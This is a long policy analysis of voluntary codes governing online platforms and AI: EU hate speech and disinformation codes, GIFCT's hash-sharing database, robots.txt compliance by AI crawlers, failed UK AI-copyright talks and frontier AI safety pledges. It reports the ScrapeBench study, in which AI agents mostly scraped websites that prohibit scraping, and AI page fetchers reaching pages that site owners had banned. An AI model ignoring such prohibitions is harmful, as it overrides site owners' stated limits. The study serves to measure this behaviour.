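The decline may have occurred because the voluntary code had become less useful to the companies as a way to avoid a law. The Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, between the fifth and sixth rounds, and good results could do little to prevent it after that. The pandemic may also have contributed, and some of the groups that ran their own tests in 2020 and 2021 thought it had distracted platforms from hate speech. The sample also changed from round to round, as different organisations took part and reported different posts.

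### What the test leaves out

Platforms could often tell when they were being tested. The Commission told them roughly when the test would happen, and a burst of reports from the same organisations would have been easy to spot. One participant told Michalon that nobody in the relevant departments took sick leave or holidays during the test. A Commission official conceded that companies probably knew about the test but doubted that this changed how they handled hate speech.

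Several groups of organisations tested this by running their own exercises at other times. In the sCAN project, platforms usually removed a smaller share of reported posts within 24 hours than they had during the official rounds. A later project, SafeNet, ran continuously from January 2023 and collected between 1,700 and 7,200 cases per platform. Most companies fell well short of the code. These organisations campaign against hate speech, and their samples differed from the official ones, but the projects' results point in the same direction. The official figures therefore probably overstate how well platforms comply during the rest of the year.

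The averages also hide large differences between countries. In one round of a smaller project, platforms assessed 98% of reported posts in Estonia and Slovakia but only 2% in Romania, although no country had more than 122 cases.

Platforms tend to handle reports from ordinary users worse than reports from experts. In 2022 the removal rate was 25.4 percentage points higher for reports sent through trusted flagger channels than for reports from general users, up from 13.5 points the year before. The Slovak organisation digiQ found a similar gap in 2025, according to INACH's *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*. Platforms removed over 85% of the illegal content it reported through expert channels, but Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess reports from ordinary users. TikTok took half an hour but left nearly 80% of the content online.

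The test counts every removal as a success, so it cannot detect wrongful ones. A platform that deleted everything reported to it would score 100%. The reporting organisations are not courts, and companies sometimes disagree with them. In 2022 Facebook disputed 15.5% of the cases it received and Instagram 16.4%. Facebook's figures also suggest that it makes many mistakes. In the first three months of 2019 it received 1.1 million appeals over content it had acted on as hate speech, and it restored 130,000 items. Those figures cover far more content than the test, and they leave out people who never appealed.

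The test also cannot measure hate speech that nobody reports, and the Commission says its figures do not represent how common hate speech is. By early 2019 automated systems were finding about two-thirds of the content that Facebook removed, so its response to notices was only part of its moderation. The Commission's 2019 assessment cites one study of the amount of hate speech. The research network VOX-Pol followed about 175 prolific "haters" on Twitter and found that their hateful tweets fell from 60,000 in 2016 to 7,400 by 2018. However, the study had no comparison group, and some of these people may have moved to other platforms or opened new accounts.

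### Removing speech without passing a law

Free-expression groups object less to the code's results than to how the Commission obtained them. Bukovská (2019), a senior director at the campaign group ARTICLE 19, makes their case most fully in *The European Commission's Code of Conduct for Countering Illegal Hate Speech Online*, a paper for a transatlantic working group on content moderation and freedom of expression. She argues that the code was voluntary only in name, since companies negotiated it under the threat of legislation. Two digital rights organisations, EDRi and Access Now, walked out of the discussions over a lack of transparency.

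The code asked companies to decide what was illegal, which courts normally do. Companies first check a reported post against their own rules, which can forbid more than the law does. The police can report a lawful post that they have no power to order offline, and the company may still remove it. A law that allowed this would need a vote in parliament, and people could challenge it in court. The code did not require companies to let people appeal when their posts were removed.

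Bukovská also questions using the removal rate to measure success. A higher rate shows that companies and the reporting groups agree more often about what should come down, but not that they are right.

The Commission replied that the code protects free expression. Its vice-president Andrus Ansip said in 2019 that the code "works because it respects freedom of expression", as quoted in LGL's *Countering illegal hate speech online*. Commissioner Věra Jourová, who initiated the code, called illegal hate speech a threat to free speech. In its 2019 assessment, the Commission called a removal rate of just over 70% satisfactory because the line between illegal and protected speech is sometimes hard to draw. It also presented the code as a supplement to criminal prosecution, not a replacement.

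This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the Commission wanted as many removals as possible, but it does not address the objection that private companies were making legal decisions without safeguards. The Digital Services Act later added some safeguards by requiring platforms to give reasons for removing a post and allowing users to take disputes to an independent body. In this respect, legislation protected speech better than the voluntary code had.

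The objection is a problem for anyone who wants voluntary codes to work. A credible threat of regulation gives companies a reason to comply, but it also gives officials influence over conduct they have no legal power to control. That influence matters much more for speech than for chemical emissions or telephone bills.

### The disinformation code and Twitter's exit

The Code of Practice on Disinformation, first issued in 2018, relies less on removal because false information is often legal. Its signatories could promise to stop advertising money from reaching sites that spread falsehoods, label political advertisements, support fact-checkers or give researchers access to data.

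The signatories adopted a stronger text on 16 June 2022, with 44 commitments divided into 128 measures. It included indicators of progress, and the signatories set up a public website for their reports and a permanent task force. Thirty-four organisations signed, more than double the number in 2018, according to the code's Transparency Centre. They included fact-checkers and campaign groups as well as technology companies.

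A company could sign the code without committing to all of it. The European Commission explains that each signatory filled in a subscription document listing the measures it considered relevant to its services. The code could therefore be stricter for some platforms than for others, and a company could reduce its obligations without leaving.

Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought the previous October, left the disinformation code at the end of May 2023. The code had no penalty for leaving. Commissioner Thierry Breton responded that fighting disinformation would become a legal obligation for large platforms after 25 August, when they had to comply with the Digital Services Act, according to eucrim's *Signatories and Commission Assess Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation*. In December 2025 the Commission fined the company, by then called X, €120 million under the act over its verification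 badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not for leaving the code.

Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok stayed after X left, and the code did not immediately collapse. A code can survive a defection more easily when a law is about to cover every company anyway.

### What changes when a code joins the Digital Services Act

The Commission and a board of national regulators endorsed the hate speech code under the Digital Services Act on 20 January 2025 and the disinformation code on 13 February. The disinformation endorsement took effect on 1 July. Both codes remain voluntary, but signing, refusing to sign and breaking a promise now have legal consequences for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

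The act already requires these services to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" they create, including risks to elections and public debate. That duty is broad, and a regulator has to decide whether a company has done enough. *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice* (Hermanns, 2025) notes that the act allows codes of conduct specifically for such risks. Following the disinformation code in full may count as an appropriate way to reduce the risk, and the Commission can use the code as a benchmark when it judges a company's measures.

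Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* explains what this means in practice. The organisation has itself signed the code. Independent auditors must check each year whether a large platform has kept its commitments. If they find a problem, the company has a month to respond to their recommendations and report to the Commission. A company may still refuse to sign or reject particular measures, but it should then be able to show that its alternatives work at least as well. An unexplained refusal can count against it in a decision on whether it has broken the act.

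This is a form of co-regulation that adds outside inspection and a regulator with the power to fine, both of which the 2018 and 2022 texts lacked. Companies also take on more when they make a commitment, because an auditor may now ask for evidence about something they could once describe in general terms in their own reports.

### The promises that companies dropped

In January 2025, shortly before the disinformation code's conversion, the large platforms submitted new subscription documents. Democracy Reporting International compared them with the 2022 versions and found that the average service had signed up to about 77 of the 132 available items in 2022 but only 53 in 2025, a fall of 31%. Adding up its figures for each company's services gives the following totals:

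| Company | Services | Measures in 2022 | Measures in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 3 | 223 | 101 | −55% |
| TikTok | 1 | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| Google | 3 | 216 | 155 | −28% |
| Meta | 4 | 292 | 253 | −13% |

Support for fact-checkers fell the most, by 64%, followed by measures on political advertising (55%) and support for researchers (52%). Commitments on running the code itself fell much less. Average subscriptions to its permanent task force, for example, fell by less than 5%. A company could thus remain active in the code while promising to do much less about disinformation.

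Google dropped every fact-checking measure for YouTube and Google Search, saying the measures were not "relevant, pertinent, nor practicable" for its services. Google, Microsoft and TikTok dropped the measures on political advertising, saying they do not accept such advertisements. That is a fair reason to drop some of the measures, but a company that bans political advertisements still has to identify them. Democracy Reporting International had found political actors getting around TikTok's ban during elections in Romania.

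LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, said fact-checking measures were out of proportion to its risks, though its own assessment had rated the risk from election misinformation as high. It also cited "auditing challenges" and complained that terms such as "media literacy" were too vague. The vagueness had not stopped LinkedIn from signing the code in 2022, so its mention of auditing is the clearest evidence that the prospect of audits caused some of the withdrawals.

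TikTok kept some of its fact-checking commitments on condition that similar platforms did the same. Meta kept most of its own but reserved the right to reconsider them. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had announced on 7 January that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. If Meta withdraws, TikTok may follow, and a code can collapse this way when no company wants to accept an obligation that its competitors avoid.

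Politics is the main rival explanation for the cuts. A new American administration hostile to European content rules took office the same month, and companies may have wanted to please it. But Microsoft made by far the deepest cuts, even though Meta had been the most public about changing course. The timing fits both explanations, and the two causes could easily have reinforced each other.

The counts should also be read with caution because they give a measure about attending meetings the same weight as one about paying fact-checkers. Critics had already complained that companies only partly complied with the 2022 text, so some of the dropped promises may have had little effect in practice. Even so, the episode exposes a weakness in adding legal force to a code whose signatories choose their own obligations, because companies respond to the higher penalty for breaking a promise by promising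 less.

### Results since the conversion

The disinformation code still appeals to some organisations. Daily Tribune (2025) counted 42 signatories at the conversion, with X absent. *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA* (Torrente, 2026) reports that the French group QuotaClimat signed in October 2026 at the Commission's invitation, becoming the first signatory to specialise in climate information. But campaign groups and fact-checkers do not run the platforms, so a longer list of signatories is weak evidence of compliance.

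The European Commission announced that companies have published their first reports since the conversion. These are the companies' own accounts of what they did, and only the audits can test them. Just before the conversion, the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-backed network of researchers and fact-checkers, warned that the code could remain "performative" without stronger enforcement (EDMO (2025)).

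The revised hate speech code has 12 signatories, including X, and still asks them to review at least half of the notices within 24 hours. It was first tested in November and December 2025, and the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) concluded that the platforms involved had kept the 24-hour commitment. However, every tested platform except X classified a significant share of the cases as disputed or as errors, often because the reporting group had used the wrong channel.

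INACH's *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026), from the network of organisations that coordinated the test, gives a less favourable picture of one platform:

| Platform | Assessed within 24 hours | Removed after a report from an ordinary user |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 82% | 39% |
| TikTok | 77% | 62% |
| Facebook | 72% | 60% |
| X | 55% | 53% |
| YouTube | 20% | 27% |

YouTube's figure is probably too low. INACH relied on platforms' responses to determine when they had assessed a notice, and YouTube sent no response in 74% of cases. It may have reviewed some of those posts without replying, but outsiders cannot confirm this. The disagreement shows how much a compliance rate depends on who decides which cases count. The Commission also changed the method, so these figures are not comparable with those from 2016 to 2022.

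INACH found other problems that are not visible in a single removal rate. Platforms removed nothing that INACH members reported in Maltese, even when they supplied translations. X and YouTube sometimes blocked a post in one country and left it visible elsewhere. Meta's platforms removed a smaller share of posts when organisations used its trusted channel than when they reported as ordinary users, the reverse of the usual pattern.

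User complaints point to similar failures. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes under the Digital Services Act, said in May 2026 that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube were systematically failing to enforce their own hate speech rules (Davies, 2026, *Racist comments, antisemitic videos, AI deepfakes*). The centre sees only contested cases, which are likely to include an unusually high share of mistakes.

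The law provides a backstop, but enforcement is slow. In November 2026, EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) covered the Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok's "For You" feed, which precede any final decision or fine. Another edition of the newsletter that month described the Commission's enforcement of the act as understaffed. As with Global Privacy Control, a legal obligation has not by itself given companies much reason to expect a penalty.

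### A shared database of terrorist material

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) has kept its members and attracted more with very little outside enforcement. Four technology companies founded it in 2017, and it became more ambitious after a gunman broadcast his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019. Copies of such videos can spread across many platforms within hours, so each platform benefits from knowing what the others have found.

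The forum's main tool is a database of digital fingerprints, or hashes. When a member finds a terrorist video, software converts it into a string of numbers and adds that hash to the database. Other members can find copies on their own services by comparing the hash with those of their videos. They do not have to exchange the video itself or any information about who posted it.

At the end of 2024 the database held about 2.3 million hashes, according to GIFCT (2025). One item can have several hashes, so these represented about 408,000 distinct items, including 330,000 images and 78,000 videos. The forum also alerts its members during attacks that have a significant online element. It did so seven times in 2024 and 14 times in 2025, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026).

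GIFCT's membership has grown from four companies to 33 at the end of 2024 and 39 by late 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Member Forum* (2025) for the latest figure. TikTok and the AI company Anthropic were among those that joined in 2025.

Companies have a much stronger economic reason to join the GIFCT database than to join the other two codes. Only members can use the database, so a company that stays outside gets none of its direct benefits, which makes it a club good in Potoski and Prakash's sense. Members save the work of finding and judging material that another company has already identified, whether or not a government is threatening to legislate. The rules place little burden on members, since a match does not oblige anyone to remove anything. X left the disinformation code, but GIFCT still listed it among the companies using or connecting to the database at the end of 2024.

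The forum also sets conditions for entry. Applicants must ban terrorist activity in their rules, publish regular transparency reports and commit to respecting human rights. Four companies published their first transparency report in 2024 while working towards membership. The forum thus had a small but concrete effect on their conduct before admitting them, when it had the most influence.

Members can still free ride to some extent by using other companies' hashes and contributing few of their own. The forum's growth also does not show how much terrorist material its members have removed. Its published figures mostly describe the size of the database and the number of alerts.

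Critics object mainly to the database's secrecy. Outsiders cannot search it, and a hash is extremely difficult to turn back into the original image. Journalists, researchers and people whose posts disappear therefore cannot check whether an entry is terrorist propaganda or, for example, a news report about an attack. A mistake by one company can also spread to many others. Of the hashes labelled by type of behaviour, about three-quarters are labelled "glorification of terrorist acts", which requires more judgement to identify than a video of an attacker killing people. Only about 2% are labelled as an imminent and credible threat.

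GIFCT's main safeguard is that each member decides for itself what to do about a match. Members can also record whether they agree with an entry, but by the end of 2024 only about 2% of hashes had any feedback. Most of it was favourable, but it covered too few entries to be very reassuring. There is good reason not to publish the whole database, since terrorists could use it to check whether an altered video would escape detection, but independent researchers could inspect a sample under confidentiality rules. An outside review by START, an American terrorism research centre, led to recommendations for making the database more transparent and accurate. GIFCT said in its *Hash-Sharing Database Review* that it would implement them during 2025.

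## AI and copyright: robots.txt and the failed negotiations

For about 30 years, search engines obeyed robots.txt, a file in which a website asks automated programs to stay away from some or all of its pages. This voluntary rule had no members, audits or penalties, but it lasted because websites and search engines both gained from it. AI companies have less reason to obey it. In 2023, the British government tried to negotiate a new code between them and copyright owners, but the talks failed within a year.

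### How robots.txt works and why search engines obeyed it

A crawler is a program that follows links across the web and copies the pages it finds. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) traces robots.txt to 1994, when website owners wanted to admit well-behaved crawlers and turn away troublesome ones. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet, adopted it as a formal standard only in 2022.

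The robots.txt file sits at a fixed address on each site, lists crawlers by their self-reported names, and states which pages each may visit. A newspaper that wants to appear in Google's results but does not want OpenAI to train on its articles can allow Googlebot and disallow GPTBot. A crawler is supposed to read the file before requesting anything else, but compliance is voluntary, as with the Do Not Track header, and nothing happens to a crawler that skips the file or gives a false name.

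In *Your site, your rules*, a July 2026 post for the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, Lee and Becker summarise the old bargain as "we crawl you, and you get referrals". Search engines needed pages to index, and websites wanted the visitors that search engines sent. Search engines also lost very little by obeying robots.txt, because few sites wanted to keep them out. Even in 2026, fewer than 1% of sites using Cloudflare refused search crawlers, according to Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*.

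### What changed with AI

A company that copies an article to train a model usually sends no reader back to the publisher. AI search services and chatbots may link to their sources, but people often read only the answer. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a system of consent and payment, cites a Pew Research Center study of 68,879 Google searches made by 900 American adults in March 2025. When an AI summary appeared, people clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits and a source cited in the summary in only 1%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits. Pew did not claim that the summaries caused the difference, and Google may show summaries more often for questions that a short answer can settle.

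Publishers responded by writing more restrictions. In April 2023, rules against AI crawlers covered almost none of the text in large web datasets used for training. By April 2024, they covered more than 5% of it, and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) found that 12.7% of top sites banned AI crawlers by name and another 27.2% banned all crawlers. Zyte has an interest in the subject because it sells web scraping services, but anyone can check its count against the sites' robots.txt files.

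Website owners lost much of their reason to admit AI companies' crawlers, and many of the sites with the best material refused access. AI companies therefore had to give up more good material if they obeyed robots.txt.

### Which crawlers obey

In the most careful test, Kim and colleagues at Duke University changed the robots.txt file of one busy university website every two weeks in early 2025. The first version imposed almost no limits, the second set a 30-second wait between pages, the third limited most crawlers to one section of the site, and the last banned most of them from the whole site. For each crawler, the researchers calculated the share of requests that followed the rule. Under the ban, only requests for robots.txt itself counted as compliant.

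Average compliance fell from 62% with the delay to 31% with the single section and 26% with the total ban. Some of the compliance with the delay was accidental, since many crawlers already waited that long. The results for individual AI crawlers varied enormously:

| Crawler | Company | Promised to obey | One section allowed | Total ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 100% | 100% |
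| Amazonbot | Amazon | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Yes | 13% | 100% |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 0% | 3% |

Public promises predicted crawlers' behaviour fairly well under the total ban, though Applebot was a large exception. Some of the breaches may have come from impostors, because a scraper can call itself Applebot. Others may have come from crawlers relying on an outdated copy of robots.txt, since 15 of the 47 crawlers in the total-ban test never opened the file during those two weeks. The study covers a single site and leaves out scrapers that disguise themselves as ordinary browsers, so it probably overstates compliance across the web. It also exempted Googlebot and Bing's crawler from the stricter rules, so it cannot show how the largest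 Western search engines would have responded to them.

The company TollBit publishes figures from many more sites. Its *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reported that 13.3% of AI bot visits ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, four times the earlier rate. Digiday put the figure at 30% for the last quarter. TollBit sells tools for charging AI companies, so it benefits from alarming numbers. The rate can also rise without any change in crawlers' behavior, because new bans turn some existing visits into breaches.

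Much of the remaining dispute is about page fetchers, programs that load a page when a chatbot user asks about it. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* reports TollBit's finding that in the first half of 2026, OpenAI's fetcher, ChatGPT-User, reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had banned it by name. In December 2025, OpenAI had deleted its statement that ChatGPT-User followed robots.txt, and it now says in its documentation that the file may not apply when a person has asked for the page. Perplexity and Google take a similar position on their fetchers, while Anthropic says that all its bots obey robots.txt.

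The companies' argument has some merit. A browser does not check robots.txt when a person types in an address, and a fetcher also visits one page for one reader. But the reader may never see the publisher's page or its advertisements, which is the publisher's main complaint. OpenAI's change also shows how easily a company can leave a voluntary rule. It only had to edit a web page, without resigning from anything or persuading anyone else.

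AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, weaken the old system further. *ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) tested whether agents built on six models would scrape the landing pages of 1,626 popular websites that prohibit scraping. When simply told to scrape, five of the six agents almost never held back, and the sixth, built on Grok, held back in 11% of cases. Telling the agents to comply with the site's rules raised Claude Opus 4.6's compliance rate to 40%. When the researchers included the text of the rules and a warning about legal liability, Claude and Gemini complied about 86% of the time.

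Those figures include 1,024 sites where only the terms of service, not robots.txt, prohibited scraping. The researchers supplied their own tool for loading pages, so the test measured the models' judgement, not the behaviour of the companies' own crawlers. Anthropic's promise about its bots does not cover a customer who connects Claude to different software. The 180 people who took a similar test complied about as rarely as the agents did.

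### Technical blocks and paid access

Websites have started to block AI crawlers instead of just asking them to stay away. According to TollBit, the number of sites blocking or redirecting AI bots rose by 336% in the year to mid-2025. Cloudflare is the most important company in this shift because more than 20% of web domains use its network, so it can reject a crawler before the request reaches the site. In July 2025 it introduced a one-click block on AI bots and a marketplace where sites could charge for each crawl. A year later it moved towards paying publishers when an AI company uses their material in an answer.

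This makes Cloudflare a gatekeeper like those that help enforce advertising codes. Lee and Becker call the loss of trusted status across Cloudflare's network "a deterrent with teeth". They also announced that from 15 September 2026, customers who blocked AI training would automatically block crawlers used for both training and search, including Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's.

Cloudflare dropped that plan. On the day it was due to take effect, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced an arrangement with the three companies that let sites refuse training and stay in search results. Cloudflare now adds a customer's refusal to robots.txt as a line. Southern's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (2026) reports that Google and Apple honour such refusals, and Rijo writes that Microsoft's Bing plans to do so from early 2027.

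The 17% of Cloudflare's sites that refuse training are therefore relying on Google to keep its word again. Blocking Googlebot would have removed them from the search engine that many of them depend on for readers. A gatekeeper like Cloudflare can discipline a small AI company much more easily than one that its own customers need. Even blocking only AI crawlers may reduce traffic. Researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers that did so through robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

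### The arguments over unlicensed training

Robots.txt applies only to future visits by web crawlers, so it has no effect on copies a company has already made. Copyright law determines whether the company needed permission to make those copies. It gives authors control over copying but does not protect facts or ideas.

Developers argue that a model learns statistical patterns from a work and does not republish it, much as a person may learn from a book without owing its author a fee for each idea. They also say that licensing everything is impractical because a frontier model needs billions of inputs. Linklaters' *UK fails to agree AI copyright code of practice* notes that the owner of a work can be hard to identify and that no streamlined licensing system exists. Developers warn that restricting the data could produce worse or more biased models, and that a strict law in one country may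 just move training to another, so that the first country loses investment and its authors still earn nothing. Some non-commercial groups share part of this view. During the British talks, Creative Commons, Wikimedia UK and Research Libraries UK pressed the government on access to public data, according to National Technology News' *Open letter urges government to clarify whether public data will be used*.

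Creators reply that developers copy whole works for profit to build products that compete with the people who made them, and that a human reader cannot produce thousands of substitutes a day. They regard a right to opt out as a poor remedy because it puts the work on the person whose material is being taken. A photographer, for example, cannot edit the robots.txt of every newspaper that has published her pictures, and rarely knows which models have used them. The growth of paid licensing also weakens the claim that licensing is unworkable. In March 2026 a House of Lords committee largely agreed with creators, finding that the threat to them came from widespread unlicensed use and limited transparency rather than outdated law (SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026)).

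American judges have not settled whether training AI on copyrighted work is legal. In June 2025 William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's use of books for training was fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Two days later another judge in the same court, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a similar case but wrote that such training would often be unlawful, because a flood of machine-written books could destroy the market for the originals. The economic claims are also unsettled. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the evidence on how copyright affects AI development in Britain limited and uncertain.

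### The British talks of 2023

British law allows people to copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, if the research is non-commercial, so a company training a commercial model in Britain would generally need a licence. The government had earlier proposed extending the exception to commercial uses, with no way for copyright owners to opt out, but it withdrew the plan after the music and publishing industries protested, as Wolters Kluwer's *UK's short-lived dream for a code of practice on genAI and copyright* recounts.

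In March 2023 the UK government accepted a recommendation from its chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, to clarify how copyright applied to generative AI, and promised a voluntary code by the summer (Computer Weekly). According to the law firm CMS, an AI company that committed to the code could expect a copyright owner to offer it a reasonable licence in return. The government warned in *The government's code of practice on copyright and AI* (2023) that it could consider legislation if the talks failed or companies did not adopt the code.

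The Intellectual Property Office, the agency responsible for copyright, chaired the working group, which first met on 5 June 2023. Its members included OpenAI, Stability AI, Microsoft and IBM on one side, and the BBC, Getty Images, UK Music and the British Copyright Council on the other. Getty was already suing Stability AI over its use of Getty's photographs. The group was to identify creators' concerns and the barriers to data access, then set out what each side should do about them.

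The talks missed their summer, autumn and year-end targets. The full group last met on 12 October, according to Pinsent Masons (2024), a law firm that followed the negotiations. On 2 February 2024 a House of Lords committee said that the process could not continue indefinitely and that ministers should prepare to legislate if it produced no result by spring. Four days later the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* announced that the group "will not be able to agree an effective voluntary code".

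Outsiders know little about the negotiations. The terms of reference ruled out publishing summary notes, and the government later refused a request in Parliament for the minutes (Parallel Parliament). The Wolters Kluwer article guesses that copyright owners wanted compulsory licensing, while developers wanted low flat rates or argued that training did not count as copying. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told the Lords committee that the two sides had found some common ground on transparency. That is plausible, because a developer can disclose something about its data without conceding that it owes anyone money.

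The article attributes the failure to the process as well as the conflict. The government picked the members without an open call, and groups such as advocates of open licensing may have been left out. The terms of reference also said that participants would not have to endorse the results on behalf of their employers, so even if they had agreed on a text, companies would still have needed persuading to follow it.

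### Why neither side had to settle

A standard economic model of lawsuits helps explain the failure. Two sides who disagree about a payment can strike a deal only if

(r − q)·W ≤ k₁ + k₂

Copyright owners would receive a payment W if a court or Parliament decided in their favour. The owners put the chance of such a decision at r, and the developers put it at q. Continuing the dispute would cost the owners k₁ and the developers k₂. The owners will accept no less than r·W − k₁, and the developers will pay no more than q·W + k₂.

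| Invented example, with W = 100 | Owners' minimum | Developers' maximum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners expect to win (70%), developers expect them to lose (30%), fighting costs each side 10 | 60 | 40 | No deal |
| A ruling brings both estimates to 50% | 40 | 60 | Deal between 40 and 60 |
| Estimates still 70% and 30%, but fighting costs each side 25 | 45 | 55 | Deal between 45 and 55 |

Both sides in the British negotiations probably thought that waiting would bring a better result than signing, and each had reason to. Copyright owners believed that existing law already required licences, and they had just defeated the government's proposed exception. Developers had seen the same government propose that exception, and they could train in countries with looser rules whatever Britain decided. The minutes are secret, so this is an inference from the two sides' public positions, but their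 conduct after the talks supports it.

The government's threat to legislate did not help much, because nobody knew whom the law would favour. When American regulators threatened rules on phone bills or online tracking, companies knew which side would lose. In Britain, copyright owners might hope for a duty to disclose training data and developers for a broad copyright exception, so the threat gave neither side a reason to concede.

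### From the failed code to late 2026

A new government tried again in December 2024, this time with a consultation on changing the law. It set out four options: leave the law alone, require licences in all cases, create a broad exception for data mining, or create an exception that let owners opt out and required developers to be more transparent. Ministers preferred the last, which looked like a compromise. Most of the 11,520 responses rejected it. Many came from creators using template letters, so the total reflects how well the creative industries organised more than it reflects public opinion. But some AI companies and researchers also disliked the proposal, because other countries had more permissive rules.

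Parliament argued over the issue while passing the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The act left copyright law on AI training unchanged and only required the government to publish a report and an economic assessment. In July 2025 ministers set up new working groups, whose members included OpenAI, Amazon, Meta, Sony Music and The Guardian (UK government). Gill Dennis, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, warned that such groups had already failed once and could reach the same impasse.

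In its report of 18 March 2026, the government abandoned the opt-out as its preferred policy and put nothing in its place. It found no consensus, promised not to change the law until it was confident of the results, and declined to intervene in the licensing market. On transparency, it proposed to develop best practice with industry, close to the idea that had survived the 2023 talks. Caroline Dinenage, the chair of the culture committee, wrote in a letter of 13 October that the government had yet to say what regulation it intended, and asked which minister was now responsible (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

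The courts have been slow as well. Getty's case produced a High Court judgment in November 2025, but DLA Piper (2026) notes that Getty had dropped many of the most interesting claims at trial. One was its claim about the training itself, which it gave up because it lacked evidence that Stability AI had trained the model in Britain. Getty lost most of what remained and took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. The appeal will leave other questions open, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. More than three years after the working group first met, both sides can still hope to win.

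### Licensing deals and the Anthropic settlement

Individual companies were making deals while the British talks were failing. OpenAI licensed material from the Associated Press in July 2023 and from the German publisher Axel Springer that December. Its May 2024 agreement with News Corp was worth more than $250 million over five years, according to the Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns.

Licensing deals are easier to reach than a code. One publisher with a large archive can sell access to it in a single contract, while a code has to suit photographers, songwriters and broadcasters at once. The developer also gets more than permission, such as a reliable feed of current news. But a contract with News Corp does nothing for a freelance illustrator. Most terms are also secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the prices are fair or how much they reflect the material's value rather than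 fear of a lawsuit.

Some copyright owners both sue AI companies and license work to them. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and licensed its journalism to Amazon in May 2025. Universal Music sued the AI music company Udio in 2024, then settled in October 2025 with an agreement to build a licensed service.

The authors' case against Anthropic is the clearest evidence that legal risk changes what a developer will pay. In June 2025 Judge Alsup ruled for the company on training, but he also found that it had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries and that fair use did not excuse keeping them. In July he allowed the authors to sue on behalf of everyone whose books were in two of those libraries. American law generally sets damages at $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Damages for the roughly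 480,000 works that qualified could therefore have ranged from $360 million to $72 billion.

Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work, and to destroy the pirated files. In the bargaining model's terms, the ruling on piracy brought the two sides' expectations closer, and the class action made the possible loss enormous. The authors also had a reason to settle, since an appeal could have overturned the piracy ruling or the class certification.

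The settlement released Anthropic from claims over past conduct, but it gave the company no licence for future models and did not establish that developers must pay to train on copyrighted books. Under Alsup's reasoning, a developer that bought and scanned a copy of each book would owe the authors nothing more. The case gave companies a strong reason to stop using pirate libraries but a much weaker one to negotiate over material they could obtain lawfully.

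### The copyright chapter of the European code

The European Union did produce a written code, the code of practice for general-purpose AI, in July 2025. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In its copyright chapter, signatories promise to adopt a copyright policy, respect paywalls and avoid known piracy sites when they crawl, take steps against infringing outputs, and give copyright owners a contact point for complaints. They also promise to follow robots.txt and other suitable machine-readable opt-outs when they collect training data.

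European negotiators had an easier task because legislators had already decided when companies may mine copyrighted works. A 2019 directive allows it if a company has lawful access to the work and the owner has not opted out. The code only had to specify how a crawler should recognise an opt-out. The designers of Global Privacy Control could similarly rely on California's definition of a sale. Independent experts drafted the code after consulting both sides, so neither side could block it by refusing to agree. Groups representing authors and publishers objected that the code did too little to protect them.

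The chapter gives robots.txt some of the legal support it lacked for training crawlers. It does less about page fetchers and agents, which load pages to answer a question and do not necessarily collect them for training. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity say robots.txt may not govern these programs.

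## Frontier AI safety pledges brokered by governments, 2023 to 2026

The European code of practice helps companies comply with an existing law. AI developers have also made safety pledges that are not tied to such a law. The White House obtained one in 2023 and another in September 2026, and the British and South Korean governments obtained one at a summit in Seoul in 2024. A fourth text, published in December 2026, grew out of a meeting that King Charles convened. The first three deal mainly with severe risks, such as models that help people build weapons or break into computer systems.

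### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed eight commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The last column of the table shows how many yes-or-no indicators a later study used to score each commitment.

| Subject | What the companies promised | Indicators |
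|---|---|---|
| Testing | Have staff and outsiders attack models to find dangerous behaviour, known as red-teaming | 3 |
| Sharing information | Tell governments and other companies about risks and attempts to get around safeguards | 4 |
| Model weights | Protect unreleased weights from hackers and insiders | 3 |
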